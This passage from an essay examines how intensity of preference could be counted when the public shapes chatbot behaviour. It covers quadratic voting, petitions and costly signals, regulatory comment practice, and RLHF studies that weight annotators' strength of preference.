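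Lalley and Weyl class storable votes with the flat-price rules, which they say lead to dictatorship by the most intense voters. This seems too harsh on the bonus vote. When votes divide freely, a single person can win X if the other 99 have spent everything on Y. If each voter has one bonus vote, a minority needs more than a third of the voters to win X, even if all its members use the bonus on X and all their opponents use it on Y. "Add one vote to whatever matters most to you" is much easier to explain to millions of chatbot users than a table of squares. For a short consultation, the simpler ballot may be worth the lost precision.

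### What a fixed budget leaves out

If X is the only question on the ballot, the credits have no other use, so everyone spends all 100 to cast ten votes. "Yes" wins by 600 to 400, which is 60 to 40 again. Voice credits therefore measure how strongly people feel about a question only relative to the other questions on the same ballot. If each of the forty cared 30 units about X and 10 about Y, instead of 3 and 1, their ballots would be the same.

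To an egalitarian this may be an advantage, because nobody gains influence by being passionate about everything. But it also means that the side with the greater total intensity does not always win. Suppose each of the forty cares 4 units about X and nothing about Y, while each of the sixty cares 2 units about both. The forty have the greater total intensity on X, 160 to 120, but they can cast only ten votes each, for a total of 400. The sixty split their credits evenly between X and Y. Because votes equal the square root of the credits used, half the credits still give each of them 7.07 votes on X, and they win it by 424 to 400.

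Whoever writes the ballot can also change the result by adding questions. Suppose a company adds four questions that the sixty don't care about. The forty care three units about each but disagree among themselves on the answers. If the forty still spend in proportion to how much they care, each has only 4.4 votes left for X, and "yes" wins 190 to 177.

The money version avoids these problems, even with a single question, because people who care less can keep their money for other uses. In one of Posner and Weyl's examples, a project would bring ten people $1,600 each, cost another ten $800 each and cost a further ten $400 each. A majority vote rejects it by 20 to 10, although the gains exceed the losses by $4,000. If everyone thinks that an extra vote has a 1% chance of deciding the matter, the three groups buy 8, 4 and 2 votes per person, and the project passes by 80 to 60. Each person pays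 $64, $16 or $4, depending on their group, and gets $28 back, which is far too little to make up for the losers' losses.

### What the proofs assume

The rigorous proof, in Lalley and Weyl's 2014 paper, applies to votes bought with money. A large group chooses between two options. Each person's gain or loss is drawn independently from the same bounded distribution. Everyone knows the distribution, but each person knows only her own value. People buy votes to maximize their expected gain, and a dollar is always worth the same to them. Near a tie, the outcome shifts gradually from one option to the other. Under these conditions, the expected loss of welfare compared with the best decision shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

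The derivation above assumed that p is the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl show that this is nearly true for most voters but not strictly true. When the population leans one way and the outcome switches sharply enough near a tie, ordinary voters buy so few votes that one person with an extreme value could afford to overturn the result alone. Such a person is rare, and the probability of having one falls roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the group. The winning side keeps buying votes only because of this small risk.

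The running example depends heavily on this assumption. If the sixty all realized that Y was safe and split their credits evenly between X and Y, they would win both questions again, because they would have 424 votes on X and the forty could cast at most 400.

Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that such calculations have much to do with how people would vote. They expect social and psychological forces to dominate and the features of hyper-rational play to mostly disappear. Posner and Weyl have a partial reply. If everyone overestimates p fivefold, everyone buys five times as many votes and the same side wins. The error matters only if it is related to how much people stand to gain, and they knew of no evidence that it is. But people who are passionate about a chatbot's behaviour may well also overestimate what their votes can do. Laboratory studies that Lalley and Weyl cite found votes roughly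 proportional to values, with some noise.

For voice credits, their 2018 paper relies on a shared p and adds further conditions. Voters must have a large stock of credits and face many small decisions, so that a saved credit keeps a steady value for later votes. The society must also regard its way of handing out credits as fair, meaning that the sum of people's gains in credits is the right measure of the common good. A developer that consulted the same people every month for years might come close to meeting these conditions, but a single survey with two questions would not.

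Other work has extended the theory without removing this difficulty. Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, extended the money version to choices among several alternatives by people with limited budgets. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, defined a version with credits, which they thought the most likely to be used in practice and which nobody had studied rigorously. They argued that the results for money carry over in large groups, because each person would spend so little that a cap on spending would make no difference. That is true of dollars, which people would rather keep, but under their definition unspent credits are worth nothing, so people would spend them all and a choice between two outcomes would again be decided by headcount.

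### Wealth and the sale of votes

Most people's first objection to buying votes with money is that the rich would buy more of them. Lalley and Weyl cite Ben Laurence and Itai Sher (2017) for the worry that using real money may be unjust when wealth is unequal. Part of the problem is that willingness to pay is a poor measure of how much people care. Suppose a dollar matters five times as much to each of the sixty as to each of the forty. On Y, each of the sixty cares three units but will pay only what one of the forty would pay for 0.6 of a unit. People buy votes in proportion to their willingness to pay, so the forty win Y by 40 to 36, even though there are more of the sixty and each cares three times as much. Majority rule would have chosen the right side. If views on Y had nothing to do with wealth, both sides would have the same mix of rich and poor and the distortion would cancel out.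 Using money is therefore most dangerous on questions that divide rich from poor, such as whether a free assistant should carry advertising.

Posner and Weyl reply that squaring the cost of votes limits the power of large fortunes. To outvote a thousand people who spend $1 each, a rich opponent would have to spend more than $1 million. They calculate that €2.5 billion would have bought Silvio Berlusconi, the media magnate who became Italy's prime minister, 50,000 votes, less than 0.2% of the total in an Italian general election. Wealthy people already buy influence through lobbying and donations, and under quadratic voting their payments would at least go to everyone else. Their reply is a fair answer to the fear of a single billionaire, but it is less help against a large, comfortable class of people who can each spare $100 when others can spare $1.

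Laurence and Sher also object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence major public decisions, whatever those decisions turn out to be. If Ann and Bob are equally rich and Ann buys more votes, Bob has no complaint, because he could have done the same at the same sacrifice. But if Bob is too poor to buy any, he is hardly better placed than someone without the right to vote. Laurence and Sher accept that money already distorts politics, but think it worse to write the advantage of wealth into the voting rules, because a society that does so declares that it does not care about giving everyone an equal say.

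Posner and Weyl argue that the taboo on vote buying exists for a good reason, because under majority rule a market in votes would favour the rich and those with the strongest preferences. They think a quadratic price removes that reason, and they point out that shareholders already buy votes along with their shares. They would still ban private deals, because a person could avoid the rising price of extra votes by paying others to vote on her behalf.

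Posner and Weyl's most provocative example is Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California with 52% of the vote. They suppose that the ban was worth about $6,000 each to the supporters who made the difference, and stopping it was worth about $20,000 each to half as many opponents. If an extra vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result, each of these supporters buys three votes, each of these opponents buys ten, and the ban fails. They admit that the ban would have passed if the minority had been too small or too poor. They answer the objection that a right should not depend on what people will pay for it by arguing that courts and legislatures recognize rights only when those rights have enough political support. This is plausible as history, but it does not show that the ban would have been more just if gay couples had been poorer.

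Equal voice credits meet most of these objections. Posner and Weyl offer them as a fallback with smaller efficiency gains. Laurence and Sher call the idea promising and compare voters to people who jointly own several objects. One owner cannot demand sole use of an object just because she cares about it more, but the owners may agree to divide the collection. A budget of credits lets voters do something similar. For a chatbot with users in rich and poor countries, credits are surely the only version worth considering.

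Marginal Revolution's *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (2015) praises the quadratic price as a new idea, which is rare in economic theory, but objects that formal efficiency is too narrow a standard for judging political processes. The proofs of efficiency take everyone's preferences as given, but people also form preferences in the course of voting. This matters for AI because many users have never thought about the questions a developer might ask them, so a precise record of how they divide 100 credits may capture only their first impressions.

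Credits also wouldn't correct for external preferences. Suppose the forty followed Dworkin's advice on the jokes about religion and voted only on what they wanted in their own conversations. Each would then care one unit about X and one about Y, and "yes" should win X. But the forty would divide their credits evenly, cast 7.07 votes each on X, and win it by 283 votes to 190.

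## The case for treating mobilization and repeated effort as signs of strong preference

A quadratic ballot works only if someone writes the questions and hands out the credits. Most people who want to change how a chatbot behaves have never seen one, and instead write to the company, sign petitions, lobby their friends and press feedback buttons. Pluralists, the political scientists who see democracy as a contest among organized groups, regard this as ordinary politics and think a group earns some of its influence by getting its members to turn up. If the forty spend a weekend collecting signatures about X while the sixty stay at home, both sides have shown something about how much they care.

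Elected politicians depend on such clues. Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, cites a member of Congress's remark that not one voter in 20,000 knew the member's voting record, except on the one issue that affected them. A survey could ask people how much they care, but their answers would be easier to fake than giving up a weekend, because ticking "extremely important" takes no more effort than ticking "slightly important". Hill adds that people may not know how strongly they feel, and that someone with a mild preference may not admit it if she thinks others care more.

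### How a costly signal works

Suppose each of the hundred believes that signing a petition would raise the chance of getting their way on X by one percentage point. Signing is then worth 0.01 units to each of the sixty and 0.03 to each of the forty. If it takes 0.02 units' worth of effort, the forty sign and the sixty don't, and the company learns who cares more. If it takes 0.005 units, everyone signs and the petition becomes a headcount. If it takes 0.04, nobody signs. An act therefore reveals intensity only when the effort it takes falls between what it is worth to the two groups, and signing a petition with one click may well take too little effort.

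Hill's model has three voters and two candidates who want their votes. Two voters prefer one policy and the third prefers the other. Everyone knows who is on which side, but only the voter herself knows whether she cares a little (1 unit) or a lot (more than 2 units, so that one passionate voter can outweigh two lukewarm ones). Before the candidates announce their policies, each voter can do something that takes money or effort, such as donating or going to a rally. This doesn't change any votes by itself, but the candidates learn from it whose votes depend most on the policy, and they sometimes side with the minority even though they know what the majority wants. If candidates believe that strong feelings are rare, there is an equilibrium in which only the passionate minority voter acts, and she has to do a lot. If passionate voters on both sides act, each can do less.

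An AI company resembles Hill's candidates in so far as it fears losing customers, as OpenAI may have done when it restored GPT-4o.

Hill finds that action that takes effort can raise total welfare if the minority cares enough, although the majority loses. But the effort is also a loss. Changing X from "yes" to "no" raises the total satisfied from 60 units to 120. If each of the forty spent 1.5 units' worth of time on the campaign, that would cancel the whole gain. They might willingly spend more, since winning is worth three units to each of them. Voice credits avoid this loss because spending them uses up nothing people could use outside the ballot.

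In the best-known model of costly protest, Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), a political leader tries to infer citizens' private information from the size of a protest. Some extremists take part whatever they know, in order to manipulate the decision, so the leader learns nothing from their participation. Moderates who are almost indifferent stay at home. The leader learns only from moderates who have enough at stake to act and whose decision to protest depends on what they know. The leader therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists and changes policy if enough protesters remain. Similarly, a company that expected 5,000 devotees to sign any petition against retiring a model would learn little from 6,000 signatures but a lot from 21,000.

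This is sensible if the company wants to find out whether it has made a mistake, but if it wants to know how much people care, it would be discarding the 5,000 who care most. Anyone who cites costly signalling in favour of a petition has to decide whether the signatures are meant to show that the company made a mistake or how much people care.

Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, also study what protesters know rather than how strongly they feel. They call protests, petitions and polls "informal elections", because no rule fixes how turnout determines the decision. In their model some activists always take part, which makes the turnout noisy. If it is too noisy, the policymaker ignores it, so people with useful information stop taking part and the turnout becomes even less informative. Making it harder to take part can help when the policymaker's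 preferences differ greatly from the citizens', because it makes the turnout more credible. A company that saves money by retiring a model may be such a policymaker, and it can dismiss effortless clicks more easily than a protest that took people some trouble.

### When voluntary voting counts intensity

In these models, someone has to interpret the turnout and make the decision. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) shows that ordinary majority rule can take account of intensity without this interpretation. In its opening example, 51% of a population slightly favour one candidate and 49% strongly favour the other. If everyone votes, the 51% win. If voting is voluntary and takes some effort, the 49% turn out at a higher rate, and in a large electorate they almost certainly win.

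The argument resembles the one for quadratic voting. A person who would gain v from winning, and who has a probability P of casting the deciding vote, votes if the burden of voting, c, is less than Pv. If people's burdens are spread evenly from zero upwards, the share who vote is proportional to Pv, so someone who cares three times as much is three times as likely to vote. Each side's expected vote is then proportional to P times its total intensity, which is its number of members times their average intensity.

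If turnout is 10% for each unit of intensity, 30% of the forty and 10% of the sixty vote on X. "No" wins 12 to 6, the same 2-to-1 ratio as the total intensities.

P is slightly higher for the side that is behind, because an extra vote for that side is more likely to matter. This "underdog effect" brings more of the sixty to the polls and makes the margin smaller than 2 to 1. It cannot put "yes" ahead, because the forty would then have the higher P as well as the greater total intensity, and "no" would get more votes. Krishna and Morgan show that when people are also unsure how the population divides, the expected vote ratio in a large election approaches the square root of the intensity ratio. On X this would be about 1.4 to 1, still in favour of "no".

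If the electorate is large, the effort of voting doesn't have to be uniformly distributed across people. As the electorate grows, P, the chance that one vote decides the outcome, falls towards zero, so only people who find voting almost effortless vote. Over such a short range, almost any smooth distribution is close to uniform. A 10% minority can therefore beat a 90% majority if its members care more than nine times as much.

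Majority rule is the only threshold that works this way. Suppose the assistant already does what the sixty want, and the company will change it only if "no" gets two-thirds of the votes. For "no" to win under Krishna and Morgan's formula, its total intensity must be more than four times that of "yes", not just twice. The higher threshold makes a "yes" vote more likely to decide the result, so "yes" supporters also turn out more. The forty would lose because they have only twice the intensity, 120 units against 60.

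The result requires that people vote only to affect the outcome, and that the burden of voting be unrelated to what they want or how much they want it. Voting must be almost no burden for some people, but not for everyone. If it is no burden to anyone, or is compulsory, the side with more supporters wins regardless of how strongly people feel. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015) allowed the size of the electorate to vary much more widely. They identified conditions under which the option with the greater total welfare still wins, and showed that it may lose without them.

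### Unequal costs and other reasons to take part

The result on Question X depends heavily on whether taking part requires similar effort from both groups. Suppose it takes the sixty a quarter as much effort as the forty, perhaps because the feedback form is in their language. The sixty are now four times as likely to vote as before, so 40% of them do, while 30% of the forty still do. "Yes" wins 24 to 12, where before it lost 12 to 6, even though the intensities haven't changed.

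The difficulty of taking part is often related to how much a person has at stake. A user who depends on a voice feature because she can't type easily will also find it harder to fill in a petition, so the people with the most to lose may be the ones whose effort is least visible. A company could correct for this if it knew how hard taking part was for each group, but measuring that is about as hard as measuring how much people care.

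Even when taking part is equally easy for everyone, people do it for reasons unrelated to changing the result. Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, cite an estimate that one vote had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election. Someone who cared only about deciding it would have had almost no reason to vote. People vote out of duty, because they enjoy it, or because their neighbours will know if they don't. Once many people have such reasons, Krishna and Morgan's effect almost disappears.

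A petition can go the same way. Imagine a million users who divide on X as the hundred do, 600,000 to 400,000. Suppose that, for each unit of intensity, 0.1% of the users on a side sign because they want to change the result. This gives 600 signatures for "yes" and 1,200 for "no". Suppose another 1% on each side sign because a friend asked them to. This adds 6,000 signatures for "yes" and 4,000 for "no", and "yes" wins by 6,600 to 5,200. Intensity still gives "no" a lead of 600 among the first group of signatures, but the second group reflects only headcount and gives "yes" a lead of 2,000.

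That calculation assumes that people on both sides are equally likely to have an obliging friend. Kaplow and Kominers prove that if how hard people find it to vote, or why they vote, can depend on what they want, any population can produce any result. Sometimes this favours people with stronger preferences, for instance if they also get more satisfaction from taking part. But if people enjoy voting only for options close to their own views, those with the strongest views may stay at home when both options are moderate. A large turnout doesn't guarantee that the people who took part resemble everyone else, so a company can't solve this problem by waiting for more signatures.

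The theory of costly voting explains why effort can be evidence of how strongly people feel, but it doesn't justify inferring intensity directly from the total number of responses. A sudden rise in complaints from people who seldom complain is good evidence that something matters to them. Comparing totals from groups that differ in spare time and number of friends online gives much weaker evidence.

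### A second click and a new recruit

Pressing a button twice also takes more effort, and pooled feedback rewards it. Whether that effort deserves to count depends on how much harder each extra act is than the last. In *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms*, Eguia and Xefteris analyse contests in which people can do as much as they like for their side, each extra act is harder than the last, and the side with more total effort is more likely to win. In a large society, they find the same pattern as for votes priced at n to the power a, where a higher power brings the result closer to a headcount. The pattern holds even if the burden of effort doesn't follow an exact power, because only the burden of very small efforts matters. On X, the forty win as long as the power is below about 3.7. As the power falls towards 1, each extra act becomes almost as easy as the one before, and the number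 of people on each side stops mattering.

Clicking is close to that extreme. The hundredth click takes about as long as the second, so a handful of devoted people can keep going until they outweigh a crowd. They may well care more than anyone else, but their total would mainly show how long they were willing to keep clicking. Spare time distorts these contests as wealth distorts votes bought with money. Using American household incomes of $28,000 and $142,000, Eguia and Xefteris calculate that the richer household would have about five times as much influence if the cost of votes rose with the square of their number, and 1.7 times as much if it rose with the fourth power.

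Recruiting other people has a better claim to count than clicking repeatedly, partly because recruiting usually gets harder as it goes on. Close friends sign first, acquaintances need persuading, and most strangers walk past. Recruiting also requires other people to agree, at least enough to sign, which a second click does not. Recruits who use the assistant will also have to live with the result. This is a reason to let mobilization affect decisions even where a company allows only one vote per account.

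Recruitment can still mislead, since a signature given as a favour to a friend reflects the strength of the friend's preference rather than the signer's. Recruiting more people also doesn't take more effort for everyone. A person with a large following can reach a million people with one post as easily as ten.

Giving weight to repeated effort is easier to defend when each act adds something new. A user who writes three pages about how an assistant fails with a screen reader has worked harder than one who clicks three times, and the company can learn from what she wrote. A user who rates fifty different answers gives the company information about each of them. But neither user should count as fifty people in decisions about the assistant's values.

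### An open call for training material

In June 2025 Elon Musk made an unusually direct appeal for public input on training Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. He asked users of X, the social network he owns (formerly Twitter), for "divisive facts", which he described as "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The Decoder reported that they were to post their examples directly under his message. He also planned to have a new version of Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result.

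Many replies were false. PolitiFact found people asserting that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios reported examples of Holocaust denial.

As a measure of preference intensity, the call had most of the faults of low-effort participation. A reply took a few seconds, the people who replied were those who happened to see Musk's post, and users who were content with Grok had little reason to write. Musk had also told people what kind of answer he wanted. More fundamentally, the call asked for facts. Coyne distinguishes annotators who supply evidence from those who have some authority to decide. If the replies were evidence, it was irrelevant how strongly people felt, and a falsehood that a thousand people posted would still have been false. If they were votes on what Grok should be like, people who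 disagreed needed an equal chance to vote, and someone had to say how the votes would count.

### How institutions limit the power of numbers

American government agencies have dealt with organized campaigns for much longer than AI companies have. Before an agency makes a rule, the law usually requires it to invite and consider "data, views, or arguments" from the public. The *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov, the website that collects these comments, says that "the comment process is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters. The law firm Cultural Heritage Partners (2026) explains in a guide for commenters that agencies must respond to distinct arguments rather than to each comment, and that they need not give an argument more weight because many people made it.

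Experts on administrative law disagree about whether the number of comments should count for anything. In April 2021 a committee of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, considered a draft recommendation, *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021). The draft stated that commenting was "not a vote or referendum" and that the information in comments mattered more than their volume. Campaign groups objected in a statement published by Free Press. They feared that the proposal would disparage comments from real people, which they wanted agencies to keep separate from fabricated ones. Mendelson (2021), a senior fellow of the Conference, urged it not to imply that mass comments or the public's "views" were irrelevant.

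The final text, in the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), leaves out the sentence about votes. In a footnote, the Conference declines to address how much weight, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments on one side. It suggests that organizers submit one comment with many signatures, and it says agencies may post one example of identical comments if the totals they report include every copy. Agencies can then focus on the arguments, while everyone else, including elected politicians, can still see how many people took the trouble to write.

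AI companies could adopt the same practice, but treating comments as "not a vote" suits some questions better than others. If users complain that an assistant gives dangerous medical advice, one careful comment from a pharmacist should outweigh a thousand form letters. Whether the assistant should write jokes about religion depends much less on facts that an expert could supply. On that question, the public can mostly tell the company how many people object and how strongly.

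*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a way to let mobilization influence the agenda without letting it decide the result. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would receive three months of briefings, serve for two years, and select three constitutions for AI models. A developer would have to train a model on one of the three only if it wanted to sell that model to the federal government. Members of the public could put a constitution before the council by collecting 100,000 electronic signatures. AI companies and a handful of research organizations could submit constitutions without signatures.

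Under this plan, a campaign needs 100,000 signatures and gains nothing from more, so it has no reason to keep growing after that. Intensity still helps a group reach the threshold. If people signed in proportion to how much they cared about X, the million users in the earlier example would produce 100,000 signatures for "no" by the time "yes" had 50,000. But the threshold is high, and the petition to keep GPT-4o would have needed almost five times the 21,000 signatures that La Opinión reported. Small groups would fail however strongly they felt, while a celebrity with a large audience might succeed in an afternoon.

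Once a constitution reached the council, people who shared the forty's view would very probably be a minority there, as they would on any large panel chosen by lot. But the council would choose three constitutions, so it could include one that the forty preferred, and developers could then offer both kinds of assistant.

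## Whether strength of preference can be measured and compared between people

The arguments for counting intensity have all used numbers like 3 and 1, as though a unit meant the same for everyone. A woman among the forty cares three units about X and one about Y, while a man among the sixty cares one unit about X. These numbers imply that she cares more about X than about Y, and more about X than he does. She can judge the first comparison by thinking about her own priorities. But neither has felt the other's preferences, so neither can say whether her "very strongly" is stronger than his.

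There is good evidence that people can report their own priorities, and AI researchers have begun to train models on these reports. Comparing how strongly different people feel is much harder, and most methods that appear to do it rely on an assumption about what the result should be.

### What a person's choices reveal

Suppose a person cares about two issues, X and Y, and can either have her way on Y for certain or take a one-in-three chance of having her way on X. If she finds the two options equally attractive, X matters three times as much to her as Y. But she would choose the same way whether her intensities were 30 and 10 or 0.3 and 0.1. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a general version of this for a person's preferences among language models. If a set of scores fits her preferences, so does the same set multiplied by any positive number. Her choices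 determine the ratios between her scores but not their overall size, so they can't show whether she cares more about X than someone else does. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison.

Strength of preference is also hard to compare between people in surveys. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) see no guarantee that two people who each spend nine voice credits on a proposal care about it equally. Ordinary rating scales are no better, because one person may call a dozen issues "extremely important" while another reserves the phrase for matters of life and death.

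People compare strength of feeling every day. When a host gives the comfortable chair to the guest with a bad back, nobody objects that she can't compare her guests' discomfort. She relies on what she knows about back pain rather than asking each guest to rate their discomfort. A company that gives extra weight to users who can't type is judging how much is at stake for them in the same way.

### Three ways to put everyone on the same scale

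A company that adds up people's reports must decide how large each person's numbers may be. A rating scale lets everyone give the top score to whatever they care about most. Another option is to give everyone the same number of points to divide among the questions. A third is to give everyone equal voice credits, with n votes using n squared credits. People who use the same number of credits then have the same sum of squared votes, so their votes have the same variance, measured from zero, which represents indifference.

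These choices can matter a great deal. Suppose a ballot has four questions. Each of the sixty cares one unit about every question, while each of the forty cares four units about X, three about Y and nothing about the other two. Everyone answers honestly and in proportion to how much they care.

| What everyone is given | Result on X | Result on Y |
|---|---|---|
| The same top score of 10 | Yes, 600–400 | Yes, 600–300 |
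| 100 voice credits | No, 320–300 | Yes, 300–240 |
| 100 points to divide | No, 2,286–1,500 | No, 1,714–1,500 |

The preferences are the same in every row, but each row has a different pair of winners. A common top score favours people who care equally about everything, since each of the sixty can give a 10 to all four questions. Dividing points favours people who care about only a few things, and voice credits fall in between. In the original version of the running example, all these methods would have produced the same winners because everyone's intensities were a 3 and a 1.

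Each method also reintroduces a form of equal weighting. Every total in the table would be the same if the forty had cared a hundred times as much. Someone who depends on the assistant to do her job gets as many points as someone who asks it for a recipe twice a year. Egalitarians may welcome this, but a utilitarian would want to know how much each side stands to gain.

Some theorists have tried to show that one method is right. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) point to relative utilitarianism, which scores each person's worst outcome as 0 and their best as 1. They cite a 1999 proof by Dhillon and Mertens that it is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of desirable axioms. On a ballot of unrelated questions, a person's best outcome is winning them all and their worst is losing them all, so the gap between the two is their total intensity. Setting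 that gap to 1 for everyone has the same effect as giving everyone equal points, and "no" would win both X and Y. The axioms may be a good reason to treat people's gaps as equal, but they can't show that people feel those gaps equally strongly.

### Asking annotators what an improvement is worth

An ordinary comparison in RLHF doesn't even record which of a person's own preferences matter most to them. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this can make it impossible to find the model that person would like best, however many comparisons they make.

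The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose model A gives better medical advice on one prompt, and model B writes more elegantly on the other. Two developers both prefer A's medical advice and B's prose, but one thinks the medical advice matters more and wants model A, while the other thinks the prose matters more and wants model B. When they compare answers one prompt at a time, they make identical choices. An algorithm that receives only these choices must select the same model for both developers, so one of them will get the wrong model.

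RLHF infers strength of preference from how often people choose one answer over another, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Whitfill and Slocum think this is a poor estimate. Nearly everyone would reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would reject dangerous medical advice, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one judgement for each pair of answers, so there is no frequency to measure. When the researchers followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimization, the model ended up worse on 27% of them than when it started. The training improved answers to some prompts at the expense of others, without any information about which mattered more.

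To supply that information, they asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgements. One labeller valued replacing a response that consisted only of an error code with a proper list of data structures at 6.34. Replacing a chattier description of the nuclear family with a more formal and informative one was worth only 0.13. The labellers reported that naming an amount made each judgement take about 6 to 10% longer. No money changed hands, so they could name a high figure without having to pay it.

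The researchers then trained a model to match these amounts. If w is what a labeller would pay to move from answer y to answer y′, and r is the model's score, training minimizes the average of

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

On judgements held back from training, the model trained on the amounts had an average squared error 55.9% lower than a model trained only on which answer people preferred. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the amounts contain real information about strength of preference. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because only one of the two models was trained on the amounts. A model could reduce its error considerably just by learning the typical size of the labellers' numbers, even if it learned nothing about which improvements mattered most.

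A small experiment provides better evidence. The researchers took pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model she preferred overall. They then checked whether training on her judgements of the separate prompts favoured that model. Training that used the reported strength of each preference favoured the right model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training that used only the direction. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Using strength was right in 44 of these and using only direction was right in 16, with some cases counting for both because the labeller had no preference. People's reports of strength were therefore consistent enough to predict their overall preferences.

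The researchers also trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on simulated preferences, with another reward model supplying exact strengths. Using the strengths raised the average reward by 50%, and the model did better after 2,000 training steps than the usual method did after 14,000. Real annotators are much noisier, and the gains from their data were smaller. The model trained on the labellers' amounts produced the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for the ordinary method, though the two differed in which answers they got right. When the researchers gave more weight to comparisons with larger amounts, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. On matters of style, the model trained on amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, its win rate was 5.9% instead of 3.8%.

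None of this compares one member of the public with another. Whitfill and Slocum say they are modelling a single preference, the developer's, and not trying to combine the preferences of different people. The labellers in effect stand in for the developer, as Coyne describes some annotators doing. But the five labellers used money differently, so the researchers divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation.

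The researchers divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, and justify this with their theorem that multiplying a person's scores by a constant leaves her preferences unchanged. That is true for one person, but dividing five people's amounts by five different constants changes how much each person counts when the amounts are pooled. Suppose one labeller usually names amounts around $10 and another around $1, and they disagree about an answer. The first would win before the adjustment, and afterwards they would be about even. This is sensible for annotators who are all trying to apply the developer's standards, since a habit of naming large amounts tells us little about those standards. If the same five people were voting on their own behalf, the division would be a decision to give them roughly equal weight. The researchers are reassured that the adjusted amounts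 form a smooth distribution with a single peak. This is a good sign that nobody's amounts are wildly out of line, but it can't show that a standard deviation represents the same strength of preference for everyone.

### Inferring strength without asking

Some researchers prefer not to ask people for a number. *ResponseRank* infers strength of preference from clues such as how long annotators take to answer, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. If an annotator took 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another, the method assumes that she felt more strongly about the first. It ranks her comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger gaps between the scores of the two options.

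Some people read faster than others, so the method compares response times only within a group of similar judgements, such as those from a single annotator. It uses only the order of the times within each group. In tests on artificial data with simulated response times, it needed 61 to 83% as much data as the standard method to reach the same performance. The advantage depended on the response times, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled them.

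*ResponseRank* avoids comparing people by ranking each person's answers separately by speed, so the fastest answers of someone who barely cares rank as high as those of someone who cares deeply. Response times also can't distinguish an obvious choice from an important one. A labeller might reject a spelling mistake in a second and need a minute to spot a dangerous dose in a medical answer. The method can use agreement among annotators instead of response times, but ten people who agree may all be close to indifferent.

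A simpler way to record strength of preference is to offer more than two possible answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses from an unfiltered model, mostly on subjects related to gender, and collected 27,375 ratings on five qualities. They trained seven models on three versions of the toxicity ratings. The first version kept the original five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the second merged the answers into three categories, and the third kept only agreement and disagreement. Toxicity scores fell by 0.242, 0.225 and 0.198 respectively, so the reduction was about 22% larger with the five-point scale than with the binary one.

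Some of that difference may come from the amount of data rather than strength of preference, because the binary version left out every neutral answer. The ratings also measure how toxic people thought a response was, not how much they minded it. Someone can strongly agree that a joke is toxic and not care whether the assistant tells it.

The same data show why it is hard to compare ratings between people. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. They may have seen less harm in the responses, or needed to see more harm before ticking "strongly agree". Ali and colleagues interpret the gap as a real difference in how groups judge harm. They may well be right, but the ratings alone can't rule out the second explanation.

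### Voice credits against rating scales

Surveys outside AI offer a better test of whether people's reports of preference strength are meaningful, because researchers can check the answers against what people do afterwards. Most of these studies compare voice credits with a Likert scale, which runs from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour" and lets a person choose the strongest option on every issue.

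In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) surveyed American voters about ten proposals, including a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. They randomly assigned 1,095 people to a seven-point scale and 1,048 to a budget of 100 credits, while another 1,055 used both. They then asked everyone which issues they would like more information about so that they could take action.

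Overall, credits predicted requests for information no better than the scale did. Among people strongly in favour of a proposal, 42.3% of those who used the scale asked for information, compared with 42.8% of those who cast three or more votes with credits. The scale put all these people in one category, but credits separated them further, and those who cast only three votes were less likely to ask than those who cast four or more. A request for information is a weak test of commitment, since it takes one click.

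Using credits also made people think harder. They revised their answers about five times on average, compared with once on the scale, and spent about 30 seconds longer voting. They liked the experience slightly less, rating it 7.9 out of 10 instead of 8.5. Unusually few people cast zero votes on an issue, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some spent leftover credits on proposals they had no opinion about. A developer could mistake these votes for weak preferences.

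*I Can Show What I Really Like (2021)* applied quadratic ballots to research on how people use technology. According to a summary by the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), participants expressed their preferences among charities in one experiment and among video-watching features in another. The researchers then asked how much of a $35 prize each person would donate to each option. The donations matched answers on the quadratic ballots significantly better than answers on a Likert scale. Ballots with medium and large budgets of credits worked better than those with small ones. Part of the advantage may come from the test itself, because dividing $35 among several options is much more like dividing a budget of credits than like rating options one at a time.

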